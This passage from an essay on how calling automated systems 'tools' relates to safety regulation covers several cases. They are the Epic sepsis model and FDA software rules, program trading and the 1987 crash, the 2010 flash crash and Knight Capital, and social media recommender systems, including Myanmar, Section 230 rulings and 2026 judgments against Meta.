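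These risk scores are close to a case in which only the description of a technology changed. The same heart-risk score was a regulated device in 2025, but since January 2026 its developer has been able to sell it without the FDA's authorisation. If developers now test such scores less thoroughly, that would be good evidence that legal descriptions affect safety work. It would be weaker evidence about tool framing in particular, because the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, said the changes were meant more broadly to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The agency made the changes without asking for public comment.

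### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites estimates that sepsis accounts for 1.7 million adult hospital stays a year in the United States, and that each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4 per cent increase in mortality. Epic added a model to its electronic health record software to warn staff about patients who might be developing sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model.

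In 2021 Wong and colleagues published an independent test of the model. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* summarises their results. The model identified 33 per cent of the patients who developed sepsis, and only 12 per cent of the patients it flagged had the condition. For every 33 patients with sepsis it found, it therefore also flagged about 242 who did not have it. It scored 0.63 for telling patients with sepsis from those without, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. This was worse than earlier reports had suggested.

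At a 12 per cent success rate, staff would have to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. *Transforming sepsis management*, a review of such models, reports about 109 alerts per true case. The difference may arise because the model can flag the same patient repeatedly.

Wong and colleagues measured the model's accuracy, not how well clinicians corrected it, but their results show a weakness in relying on clinical review. A nurse can dismiss a false alarm after examining the patient, but when the model misses a patient, the nurse has no recommendation to review. Staff may still recognise sepsis by themselves, unless they have come to depend on the alarm. The FDA's guidance defines automation bias as people's tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion, and includes cases where they fail to act because nothing prompted them.

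The model is an imperfect test of the Cures Act exemption. Hospitals adopted it while the legal position of predictive tools was unclear, and under the FDA's current interpretation a sepsis alarm does not qualify, because staff must act too quickly to review its basis. The law also did not prevent hospitals from checking the model on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that hospitals commonly introduce sepsis tools without such checks. Local checks would have been worthwhile, because the first version's scores in outside tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

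In November 2022 Epic released a second version, which learns from each hospital's own data instead of using the same fixed formula everywhere, as the first did. The multicentre study tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems and found scores between 0.82 and 0.92. This is a large improvement, but performance still varied considerably between institutions and most alerts were false. The study recommended that hospitals test the model locally and find ways to silence unnecessary alerts. The release came only two months after the FDA's 2022 guidance, so the guidance probably did not prompt it.

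### How much a clinician can check

The case for the exemption is strongest for simple software. A program that warns a doctor about a dangerous combination of drugs applies published information that the doctor can look up. Requiring the FDA to review every such program would take staff away from riskier products and leave patients without the warnings in the meantime. Doctors also know things about a patient that the record doesn't contain, and they are professionally responsible for the treatment they choose. Leveson and Turner, who took software risks seriously, warned that overly strict standards can hold back progress and shift responsibility from manufacturers to the government. Companies may also stop looking for hazards once they have met the standard.

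These arguments depend on the clinician having time to review the advice. If a hospital doctor received 60 recommendations in a shift and needed two minutes to review the basis for each, the reviews would take two hours. In one of the FDA's examples of exempt software, a program ranks cancer drugs using a database of clinical studies and gives the doctor the full reports of the studies it relied on. An oncologist planning months of treatment might read some of them, but a doctor on a busy ward almost certainly wouldn't. The FDA accepts that lack of time is a problem for urgent decisions, where it says automation bias increases, and excludes them from the exemption. But a doctor who has dozens of decisions to make in a morning can also lack time to review the advice on those that aren't urgent.

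Even a clinician with plenty of time cannot detect some errors. The FDA describes a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, based on 100,000 earlier cases from ten clinics. The decision is not urgent, but the FDA would regulate the program because its developer does not adequately disclose which information it uses or what kinds of patients its data came from. Even with that disclosure, a doctor could judge only whether the program was likely to suit a patient, and could not repeat the calculation. Gonzalez and Newberger, who think the FDA has often been too cautious about low-risk software, worry that risk scores could now reach doctors without proper validation. If a program reported a risk of 8 per cent when the correct figure was 16, a doctor would have no practical way to discover the error.

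Researchers cannot easily measure how often clinicians catch such errors in ordinary work. At the 1996 workshop, David Zahniser of the medical technology company Cytyc explained that people are more attentive when they take part in a trial. An unusually high number of diseased samples can also affect their vigilance. A study in which doctors know that some of the advice may be wrong will therefore tend to overestimate how many errors they normally catch. Laboratory research on complacency has the same problem.

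The year before, the FDA had approved a different arrangement for the first two computer systems that examined cervical smears. Laboratories could use them only on slides that a person had already examined under a microscope and judged normal. That person had no automated suggestion to rely on, and the computer served as a backup, looking for abnormalities the person had missed. This saved no labour, because a person still had to read every slide.

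## Algorithmic trading

A trading algorithm is a program that decides when to buy or sell, at what price or in what quantity, and sends the orders itself. Pension funds and other large investors use these programs to split big trades. An investor who offered a million shares at once would drive the price down before selling most of them, so the algorithm might sell a few hundred at a time over several hours. Other firms make money by buying and reselling within seconds or less, which is called high-frequency trading.

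Someone supervising a trading algorithm may have no time to review its decisions. In August 2012 a faulty program at the US broker Knight Capital made about four million trades in 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 a second. If a supervisor had taken ten seconds to notice the fault and stop the program, it would already have made almost 15,000 trades. People can still limit the losses by switching an algorithm off, but preventing them takes automatic checks that block a bad order before it reaches the market.

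### Program trading and the crash of 1987

In the 1980s people still made most trading decisions, and the argument was about program trading, the buying or selling of a large basket of shares at once. One common form, index arbitrage, exploited gaps between share prices and the prices of index futures, contracts whose final value depends on a stock index. In an example from Ruder (1987), *The Impact of Derivative Index Trading on the Securities Markets*, the future trades at 318 while the shares in the index are worth 315, so a trader sells the future and buys the shares. If the index is at 320 when the future expires, the trader loses two points on the future and gains five on the shares, for a profit of three, which would be the same at any other final value. Another strategy, portfolio insurance, protected a fund by selling more and more index futures as the market fell.

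In testimony to Congress on 23 July 1987, the New York Stock Exchange called program trading an "innovative new money management tool". Paradise and Grasso (1987) concluded on the exchange's behalf that "the problem is not program trading" and that the market needed help adjusting to a new product. But they also described how these strategies could bring the market down. When prices fell, portfolio insurers would sell futures, making them cheaper than the shares. Arbitrageurs would then buy the futures and sell the shares, lowering share prices and making the insurers sell again. The exchange admitted that nobody knew whether this would happen, and it had commissioned a study due at the end of the year.

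David Ruder, the chairman of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), discussed the same scenario in a speech on 6 October. He played down talk of "automatic" trading, saying that computers alerted traders to opportunities but "generally do not automatically initiate or execute trades". He had also tentatively concluded that a trading halt of perhaps 30 minutes to an hour across all the markets would be useful. Thirteen days later the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 508 points, or nearly 23 per cent.

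Both descriptions came before the crash, and both resemble tool framing, although "tool" in the exchange's testimony meant an investment technique more than a machine. Ruder's description was probably also accurate, since a person usually decided on each trade. Neither description kept officials from seeing the hazard. They had identified it and named a remedy, and were still studying both when the crash happened.

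After the crash, several officials described program trading in even more modest terms. Wendy Gramm, the new chairman of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, wrote to the Senate banking committee that program trading was "simply" the simultaneous purchase or sale of a basket of stocks and "not a new concept" (Gramm, 1988). The economist Merton Miller, quoted in Stanford University's *Computers as innocents*, compared shutting off arbitrage to "shooting the messenger". In *Would More Regulation Prevent Another Black Monday?*, SEC commissioner Grundfest (1988) attacked "Luddite conceptions of our markets as computer crazed automata". He compared portfolio insurance to the ordinary stop-loss order, a standing instruction to sell if the price falls to a certain level.

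Gramm and Grundfest had evidence for this view. Gramm reported that index arbitrage made up only about 6 per cent of the New York exchange's volume on the day of the crash, and that it was heaviest in the first hour of trading. In the first half hour, one mutual fund group entered orders to sell 17.5 million shares, nearly three times as many as all the index arbitrage programs together. Grundfest cited research by Richard Roll of UCLA, who found that only four of the 23 major markets fell less than the US market, and that there was no link between computer-directed trading and the size of a country's fall.

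Other figures made program trading look more important. Phelan (1988), testifying as chairman of the New York Stock Exchange, cited an estimate by the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988) that arbitrage and other sell programs accounted for almost 20 per cent of sales on the exchange floor. The SEC's staff blamed no single factor, according to Ruder (1988).

Gramm used her description to argue against new legislation, so it was relevant to a safety decision. But officials who insisted that program trading was nothing new still accepted automatic limits on trading. Gramm's own letter lists safeguards already in place. None of the actively traded stock-index futures had a limit on daily price movements when the crash began, but three of the four exchanges that traded them had permanent limits by the following March. Exchanges soon went further, with a plan to close all US stock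 and futures markets for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points in a day.

### A voluntary policy for exchange computers

The crash also overloaded the exchanges' computers. Phelan testified that the New York exchange had planned for a peak of 420 to 450 million shares a day, and that many in the industry doubted it would reach 450 million before 1990. It traded more than 600 million on each of the two worst days. The exchange asked its members to keep index arbitrage off the automated order system, which freed about 15 per cent of capacity. Phelan said the planning had not been at fault, and compared the crash to a hurricane and the exchange to a skyscraper that had stayed standing while the lights flickered.

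The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, thought it remarkable that the systems had performed as well as they did, but named difficulties with some automated systems as one of two problems needing immediate attention (GAO 1988). In April 1988 the GAO reported that the exchange's computers still could not distinguish index arbitrage from other trading, so the exchange could not enforce rules about it electronically. Four of ten member firms had the same limitation and no plans to fix it, because the exchange did not require them to.

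On 16 November 1989, a month after another sharp fall in the market, the SEC announced a review policy for exchange computers. The SEC's *Automated Systems of Self-Regulatory Organizations* (1989) asked exchanges to do three main things:

- estimate how many transactions their systems could process in a day and in a 15-minute surge
- run stress tests under simulated conditions
- have an independent reviewer examine the systems every year, starting in 1991

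In its policy statements, the SEC asked exchanges to look for weaknesses that viruses, intruders, fires or earthquakes could exploit or expose. Compliance was voluntary. An audit by the SEC's inspector general in 1997 and 1998 described the statements as "not rules" and as based on cooperation between the exchanges and the SEC.

In 2014, the SEC replaced the policy with a binding rule, Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity (Regulation SCI). WatersTechnology's *SEC Votes to Strengthen Systems Compliance and Integrity* explains that it covers exchanges, some alternative trading systems and certain clearing agencies, which settle trades. These organizations must have policies for keeping their systems working, tell the SEC about failures, test their emergency plans and review their systems annually.

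The exchanges went 27 years between the 1987 crash and a binding rule. The SEC's trust in the exchanges explains its choice of a voluntary policy in 1989 better than any view about what a computer is. In that policy, the SEC praised the exchanges for their "foresight" and said they had made great strides since 1987. It did not blame users or call the computers passive aids. It relied on the exchanges to regulate themselves, as US law had long allowed, and asked for comments on whether it should mandate specific standards later.

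Attitudes to program trading itself changed faster. SEC staff found that index arbitrage and other program selling had "significantly accelerated and exacerbated" the market fall of October 1989, according to WatersTechnology's *Core Dump*. In 1990 Congress passed a bill that strengthened the agency's power to restrict such trading in volatile markets. The Los Angeles Times' *NYSE Chief Backs SEC Control Over Program Trading* reported that Phelan had already told Congress he supported SEC control. A second fall and new evidence had come between the two positions, so the change cannot be credited to wording.

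### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

By 2010 algorithms were trading directly with one another. On 6 May the US market was already falling on news of the European debt crisis. At 2.32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 stock index), worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited summary of the two regulators' joint report on what followed. The regulators did not name the seller. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) says it was widely reported to be Waddell & Reed, which said it had not intended to disrupt the market.

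The company used an algorithm that aimed to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". This rule works well when heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers, but that afternoon heavy trading often meant that high-frequency traders were passing the same contracts back and forth. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Under the 9 per cent rule, that volume would require selling about 2,430 more contracts, about 12 times as many as the traders had absorbed.

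The algorithm finished the sale in about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale at least as large, the company had combined manual orders with algorithms that also factored in price and time, and selling the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours.

The E-mini fell by more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. No human supervisor could have chosen the moment and length of that pause. Selling slowed, buyers came back, and the price started to recover shortly afterwards.

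In the markets for individual shares, the safeguards handed control back to people. Many firms' systems automatically paused trading when prices moved too far, and staff then had to work out whether the prices were real, whether exchanges would later cancel some of the trades, and whether there had been a catastrophe they hadn't heard about. Some traded by hand but could not keep up with nearly ten times the usual volume, and a significant number withdrew from the market. Each pause protected the firm that used it, but when many firms paused together, some shares had almost no buyers left.

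Orders to sell at any price then met "stub quotes", placeholder prices at which nobody expects to trade. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. The Dow lost 573 points in five minutes, according to the SEC, and closed 348 points down. Most prices had returned to normal by 3 p.m. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent above or below those of 20 minutes earlier.

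Economists disagree about how much of this the sell order caused, and the joint report contains evidence for both sides. In the 13 minutes before the lowest point, the mutual fund company's algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts. Investors with longer-term aims sold more than 80,000, including those 35,000, while similar investors bought about 50,000. That left about 30,000 contracts without a lasting buyer. If the algorithm had not been selling and everyone else had behaved the same, these investors would have bought slightly more contracts than they sold. But other investors did more than half of the selling, and they would not have behaved the same in a calmer market.

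*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, concluded that high-frequency traders did not set off the crash, but that their response to the selling made prices more volatile. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader based in London, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to fraud and to spoofing, the offence of placing such orders.

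One CFTC official called the timing of the sale "unfortunate", emphasising the customer's judgement. The joint report went further and treated the design as a cause, warning that a large automated sale can trigger extreme price movements, especially if the algorithm ignores price. Joe Saluzzi of the brokerage Themis Trading complained to CNNMoney that the report made no recommendations. By then, one safeguard was in use. On 10 June, five weeks after the crash, the SEC had approved a trial rule that paused trading in any S&P 500 share for five minutes if its price moved 10 per cent within five minutes. The agency extended the rule to more shares in September.

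### Knight Capital

Knight Capital's losses in 2012 came from its own software on an otherwise ordinary day. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces them to code the firm had stopped using nine years earlier.

Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller ones. An old feature called Power Peg had counted the shares it bought or sold so that it would stop when it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012 it installed a new feature that reused the software switch that had once turned on Power Peg. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, but a technician copied it to only seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

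On the morning of 1 August, 212 customer orders reached the eighth server and turned on Power Peg. Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending new orders long after it had filled the originals. Knight traded more than 397 million shares. By the time it stopped, it held an unintended $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and had sold short $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million.

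From 8.01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". These emails could have warned staff of the problem, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

The router did not check the orders it sent against those it received. The unexplained shares went into an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop trading. Knight's main risk-monitoring program relied entirely on people watching a screen. It gave no alerts, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the positions growing soon after the market opened, but could not quickly identify their source.

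Knight's technology team tried to fix the fault by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. This made the fault worse, because Power Peg was still on those servers too, and incoming orders now activated it on all of them. Knight had no written procedure for when staff should disconnect a faulty system from the market.

Knight had thus made people the backup for a machine they could neither keep up with nor understand in time. The SEC's order does not suggest that anyone justified this by calling the router a tool. Cost is also a poor explanation for the first mistake, because the SEC thought a written requirement for "a simple double-check" could have prevented the losses. The order points to inattention. When Knight reviewed its controls in 2011, it mostly listed the ones it had and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen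 if the router malfunctioned. That October, one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem without asking whether other systems could send mistaken orders.

### Rules for trading firms

Knight was already legally required to have better controls. In November 2010 the SEC had adopted the market access rule, which requires brokers that send orders directly to stock exchanges and other securities markets to have controls designed to block erroneous orders and orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. Each broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. Knight's chief executive signed a certificate in March 2012, but because of a drafting error it said only that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule. The SEC (2013) settled with Knight for $12 million in its first enforcement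 action under the rule.

| Measure | Date | Applies to | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US automation review policy | 1989 | Exchanges and similar bodies | No |
| US market access rule | 2010 | Brokers | Yes |
| US Regulation SCI | 2014 | Exchanges, some other trading systems, clearing agencies | Yes |
| EU algorithmic trading rules | 2018 | Trading firms and trading venues | Yes |
| US Regulation AT | Proposed 2015, withdrawn 2020 | Futures traders, brokers and exchanges | Never took effect |

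The European Union's rules, which took effect in January 2018, regulate the algorithm more directly. A firm must test an algorithm in an environment separate from the live market before using it, and must have a kill switch that can immediately cancel all the firm's unexecuted orders. Its monitoring system must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. The rules apply when a computer determines features of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, with "limited or no human intervention". They therefore exclude trading in which a person makes these decisions, much as American law exempts some medical software that a doctor can check. The exemption is easier to defend for trading, because a person who sets the terms of every order also limits how fast mistakes can accumulate.

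The CFTC proposed similar requirements for US futures markets in 2015. Regulation Automated Trading, or Regulation AT, would have required risk controls, testing and monitoring, and would have made some trading firms register with the agency for the first time. The strongest opposition was to a provision requiring firms to keep their source code available for officials to inspect without a subpoena. Firms regarded the code as their most valuable trade secret and feared that employees or hackers could steal it from the government. The CFTC revised the proposal in 2016 to require a subpoena or the approval of its commissioners, but critics still objected.

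Opponents also argued that exchanges and brokers already had risk controls, that detailed rules would soon be out of date, and that small firms would bear unnecessary costs. The CFTC withdrew the proposal in June 2020. Later that year it adopted principles that require futures exchanges to prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading but let them decide how. None of the main objections depended on calling an algorithm a passive instrument. A firm could consider its software highly autonomous and still not want the government to read its code. Lobbying and disagreement about how best to regulate would probably have defeated the proposal regardless of how people described the algorithms.

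### When the user also designs the system

The SEC treated Knight's router as the firm's instrument and held the firm responsible for everything the router did, even though nobody at Knight had decided to buy the shares or knew that Power Peg was running. This approach resembles calling the router a mere tool, but it increased the pressure on Knight to improve the design. Some people defend calling AI a tool on similar grounds, since a person or company must then answer for the harm.

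The result differs from the aviation cases because Knight was both the user and the designer. A trading firm responsible for its router can add a limit that stops it, whereas a pilot responsible for an autopilot cannot add a second sensor. The SEC's order mentions the technician who missed the eighth server but concentrates on the absence of a second check, the disconnected limits and the failures of management, so no individual became a moral crumple zone. The market access rule extends the same approach to brokers whose customers direct their own trades, requiring the brokers to have controls on those orders too rather than leave safety to the customer.

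Knight's record also suggests that liability is not enough by itself. The firm stood to lose hundreds of millions of dollars of its own money, a far stronger incentive than a $12 million penalty. It still did not connect its limits to its trading systems, because nobody had considered how the router might fail. A rule that requires testing or a kill switch makes a firm take some precautions even if it sees no danger.

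Holding each firm responsible for its own algorithm would have done even less to prevent the flash crash. Firms that stopped trading when prices looked wrong were acting prudently. High-frequency traders that sold contracts to keep their holdings small were also prudent by their own standards. The danger came from the combination of these actions, which no single firm had designed or could control.

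## Recommender systems on social media

A recommender system is software that chooses which posts, videos or accounts to show a person, and in what order. Facebook, Instagram and TikTok depend on these systems because they hold far more material than anyone could look through. Knight Capital lost its own money when its router failed, but a social media company can make money from a ranking that harms its users, and it can answer complaints by saying that other people wrote the posts.

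### How a feed ranks posts

In a lawsuit against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, computer scientist Arvind Narayanan testified that the company records what people do in its apps and uses the data to predict what each user is most likely to engage with next (New Mexico First Judicial District Court, *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree*, 2026). Meta's developers set the goals for the ranking.

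In a simple version, the system estimates how likely a user is to like, comment on or share each post. It multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen, adds up the results and puts the highest score first. Suppose it has three posts to rank for one user:

| Post | Like | Comment | Share | Report as false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cousin's wedding photo | 30% | 4% | 1% | 0% |
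| The council's flood warning | 10% | 2% | 6% | 0.5% |
| A rumour that a shop poisoned its customers | 6% | 12% | 8% | 5% |

Three sets of weights put three different posts at the top:

| Weights | Wedding | Flood | Rumour | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for a like, comment or share | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.26 | Wedding |
| 1 for a like, 5 for a comment, 10 for a share | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.46 | Rumour |
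| The same, minus 20 for a report | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.46 | Flood |

Only the company's choice of weights differs between the rows. The posts and the user's habits are the same, and each formula treats all posts alike. Facebook's actual weights in 2018 were one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction and 30 for a substantial comment, according to internal documents that the *Wall Street Journal* described in 2021.

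Recommender systems can be designed for goals other than engagement. Narayanan testified that Meta could rank for educational value, ask users more often what they value, or measure benefits over a longer period than its usual short experiments allow.

### "We build the tools"

On 29 August 2016 a student in Rome asked Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, whether the company planned to become a news editor. Zuckerberg said no, because "we build the tools, we do not produce any content" (Fortune, *Here's What Facebook's CEO Says About Those Media Company Rumors*, 2016). In a longer version of the answer, he added that Facebook exists to give people "the tools to curate" the experience they want (International Business Times, *Is Facebook Is A Tech Or Media Company?*). This is nearly pure tool framing, because it describes the reader as the editor of a feed that Facebook's software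 puts in order.

A few days earlier, Facebook had dismissed the contractors who edited its list of trending news and replaced them with an algorithm, according to TheWrap (2016). Critics had accused the editors of favouring liberals. The change made it easier for Facebook to say that nobody there was making editorial decisions, though the company had still chosen the algorithm's criteria.

After the US election that November, Zuckerberg denied that false news on Facebook had affected the result. He estimated that more than 99 per cent of what people saw there was authentic (Ingram, 2016). By December he had retreated a little. *Mark Zuckerberg Finally Admits Facebook Is a Media Company* (Ingram, 2016) describes an interview in which he called Facebook "not a traditional media company" but conceded that it did much more than distribute news.

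Zuckerberg made the August statement a year before the worst violence in Myanmar, so it was not an excuse invented afterwards. But he was answering a question about journalism, and the statement does not record a decision about safety. Facebook also had rules against hate speech at the time and paid people to enforce them, so in practice it did not leave everything to users.

### Myanmar

Cheap mobile phones brought much of Myanmar online in the 2010s, and for many people the internet meant Facebook. By 2018 about 20 million of the country's 50 million people used Facebook, according to the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Welcomes Facebook's Publication of its Human Rights Impact Assessment in Myanmar* (2018).

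In a 2018 investigation for Reuters, *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar*, the journalist Steve Stecklow pieced together what Facebook knew. The film-maker Aela Callan raised the problem of hate speech with a Facebook vice-president in November 2013. In July 2014, a false rape accusation spread on Facebook and helped set off riots in Mandalay that killed two people. In March 2015, Matt Schissler, who had worked in Myanmar, gave a talk at Facebook's headquarters about the site and anti-Muslim violence. Two months later, David Madden, a technology entrepreneur in Yangon, told staff at the headquarters that Facebook risked playing the role radio had played in the Rwandan genocide.

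Facebook had two Burmese-speaking reviewers in early 2015. Stecklow found that by mid-2018 a contractor in Kuala Lumpur employed about 60 people to review Burmese posts, or one reviewer for every 330,000 users. Software was a poor substitute for reviewers, and Facebook's automatic translation turned a post urging people to kill Muslims into "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar."

One of Facebook's early measures was a set of stickers with peaceful messages, released in 2015, that users could post under hateful comments. Sheera Frenkel and Cecilia Kang report in their 2021 book *An Ugly Truth* that the ranking system counted the stickers as engagement and showed the hateful posts to more people.

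In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, that drove more than 700,000 of them into Bangladesh. A year later, a UN fact-finding mission reported that members of the security forces should face criminal investigation for serious crimes under international law. The mission called Facebook "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" and its response "slow and ineffective". Although the mission described Facebook as a kind of tool, it still criticised the company that made it. The mission could not establish how far Facebook posts had led to real violence, and it asked for an independent study of the question.

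Facebook had meanwhile paid for its own review by the consultancy BSR, which kept editorial control. BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) covers work done between May and September of that year. When Facebook published it, the company's Alex Warofka agreed in *Facebook actions to prevent misuse of its platform in Myanmar* (2018) with its conclusion that before 2018 "we weren't doing enough" to stop people using the site to incite violence. According to Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018), the review was less of a confession than news coverage suggested.

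Facebook moved quickly once it began to act. In August 2018 it removed army-linked accounts and pages with almost 12 million followers in total, including the commander-in-chief's. By November it had 99 Burmese-speaking reviewers. It reported that in the third quarter of 2018 it had found 63 per cent of the hate speech it acted on in Myanmar before anyone complained, up from 13 per cent in the last quarter of 2017. In a later update to its post on the review, Facebook (2018) added that it had begun giving UN investigators data it had preserved in 2018. But in 2022, when the campaign group Global Witness submitted eight test advertisements containing hate speech against the Rohingya, Facebook approved all eight.

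Nearly five years passed between Callan's meeting and the hiring of 2018. Ignorance does little to explain the delay, since several people had described the hazard to staff in person. The remedy was not technically difficult either, as reviewers who could read Burmese would have helped Facebook enforce rules it already had. Stecklow's account suggests that the company expanded into Myanmar much faster than it paid for staff there. It does not show anyone refusing to hire reviewers because Facebook was only a tool.

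### Neutral tools in American law

The tool description had a more definite effect in American courts. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating a website as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. It works like a scope exemption, except that the company escapes liability because a human wrote the content rather than because a human made the decision. The protection does not cover content that the website helped to develop, so judges had to decide what counts as helping.

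In the influential case *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reasoned that a website that merely provides "neutral tools" is not responsible when someone uses them unlawfully. The defendant ran a site for finding roommates. It required users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and used the answers to decide which listings to show them. The judges held that the site had helped to develop this part of the content and could not claim immunity for it. The site kept its immunity for what users wrote in an open-ended comment box. Four years later, the same court decided that the required questions had been lawful.

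In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), victims of Hamas attacks and their families argued that Facebook's algorithms had recommended the group's posts and introduced its supporters to one another. The Second Circuit dismissed the claims. The majority considered the algorithms neutral because they matched posts to users by "objective factors applicable to any content". Chief Judge Robert Katzmann, dissenting in part, argued that when Facebook suggests a friend or a group, it sends a message of its own.

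All three sets of weights in the example above would probably pass the majority's neutral-tools test, because each applies the same factors to a wedding photo and a dangerous rumour. The main question in a defective-product lawsuit is whether the company could have chosen a safer set, but the test does not require a judge to consider it.

The Supreme Court used similar reasoning in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a case about an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for a unanimous court that the recommendation algorithms appeared "agnostic as to the nature of the content". But the Court was asked whether the companies had knowingly helped terrorists, and it did not rule on the scope of Section 230.

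The Third Circuit reached the opposite result in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). TikTok had recommended a video of a "Blackout Challenge" to a ten-year-old girl, Nylah Anderson, who died attempting it. The judges relied on a Supreme Court opinion from the previous month that had treated a curated feed as the platform's own expression. They reasoned that if TikTok's recommendations were its own expression, they were not information provided by someone else, and Section 230 did not protect them. The judges suggested that the answer might have been different if Anderson had found the video by searching for it. The courts remain divided, and in 2025 the Fourth Circuit held that Section 230 barred a claim over Facebook's ranking.

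### Verdicts and settlements in 2026

Lawyers for New Mexico planned their case against Meta around this problem. The New Mexico Department of Justice explains in a briefing that the state deliberately sued over how Meta had designed and maintained its products, rather than suing the company as a publisher.

On 24 March 2026 a jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times. At the maximum of $5,000 per violation, the penalty came to $375 million. The verdict was about misleading the public, but the Associated Press reporter Morgan Lee wrote that the jurors considered an allegation that Meta had not disclosed how its algorithms prioritised sensational or harmful content.

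A day later, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman who used their services as a child, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports that the trial judge upheld the $6 million verdict, and BNN Bloomberg's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that Meta appealed in July. The companies blamed the woman's difficult upbringing and denied that social media is clinically addictive, according to TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case*. Families have brought similar design claims against the makers of AI chatbots.

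In August the New Mexico judge, Bryan Biedscheid, ruled on a second claim, that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance. Meta's lawyers had compared the company to a polluting factory, arguing that a court may stop the pollution but not close the factory. Biedscheid accepted the comparison, treating the platforms as the factory, posts and advertisements as its products, and psychological harm and sexual exploitation as the pollution.

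He had evidence that Meta knew about the hazards. A 2018 internal report had called autoplay, endless scrolling and some notifications "addictive-like". According to a 2019 document, 26 per cent of the accounts Instagram recommended to "groomers", adults who seek out children for abuse, belonged to teenagers. He held that Section 230 did not protect Meta from the claim because the state was suing over design, and cited *Anderson* among other cases.

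Yet he ordered no changes to the content-ranking algorithms. He wrote that the state's requests were vague and would alter how Meta displayed other people's posts, which would probably violate Section 230 and the constitutional protection of free speech. He left autoplay and endless scrolling unchanged for similar reasons, and because changing them only at Meta would put it at a disadvantage against its rivals. He did forbid Meta to recommend teenagers' accounts to adults, limit under-18s to 90 hours a month, restrict notifications, and order $567 million for treatment and other services.

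For the features he left unchanged, Biedscheid relied on warnings and lessons to help teenagers and parents "identify and respond to problematic use". This makes families the backup safeguard for the feed. He had just found that the feed could create harmful feedback loops and that it was very hard for many teenagers to stop scrolling, so he did not see it as passive. The law still led him to much the same arrangement as calling the feed a mere tool would have.

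The New Mexico attorney general praised the judgment but complained that decades-old laws still limited how far his office could protect children, KANW (2026) reports. The two awards total $942 million, which is less than six days of Meta's earnings, based on the annual profit of about $60 billion given by Fortune (2026). Meta has said it will appeal, according to PBS NewsHour.

Three weeks later Meta agreed to a settlement with most other states that went further than the judge had, though it still needed a court's approval. Its terms include a two-hour daily limit that only a parent can lift, an independent auditor, and an option for under-18s to have a feed that no algorithm personalises (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta*, 2026). Meta would pay between $12.2 billion and $17.1 billion, depending on whether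 its rivals accept similar terms (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). That condition addresses Biedscheid's worry about singling out one company.

In October, a judge in a separate case ordered Meta to pay New Mexico a larger sum, $25 billion, according to Scripps News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026). The penalty was for false statements, not the design of the feed. The jury had found 26 wilful falsehoods on subjects including privacy, hate speech and misinformation, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*.

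### Risk assessments in the European Union

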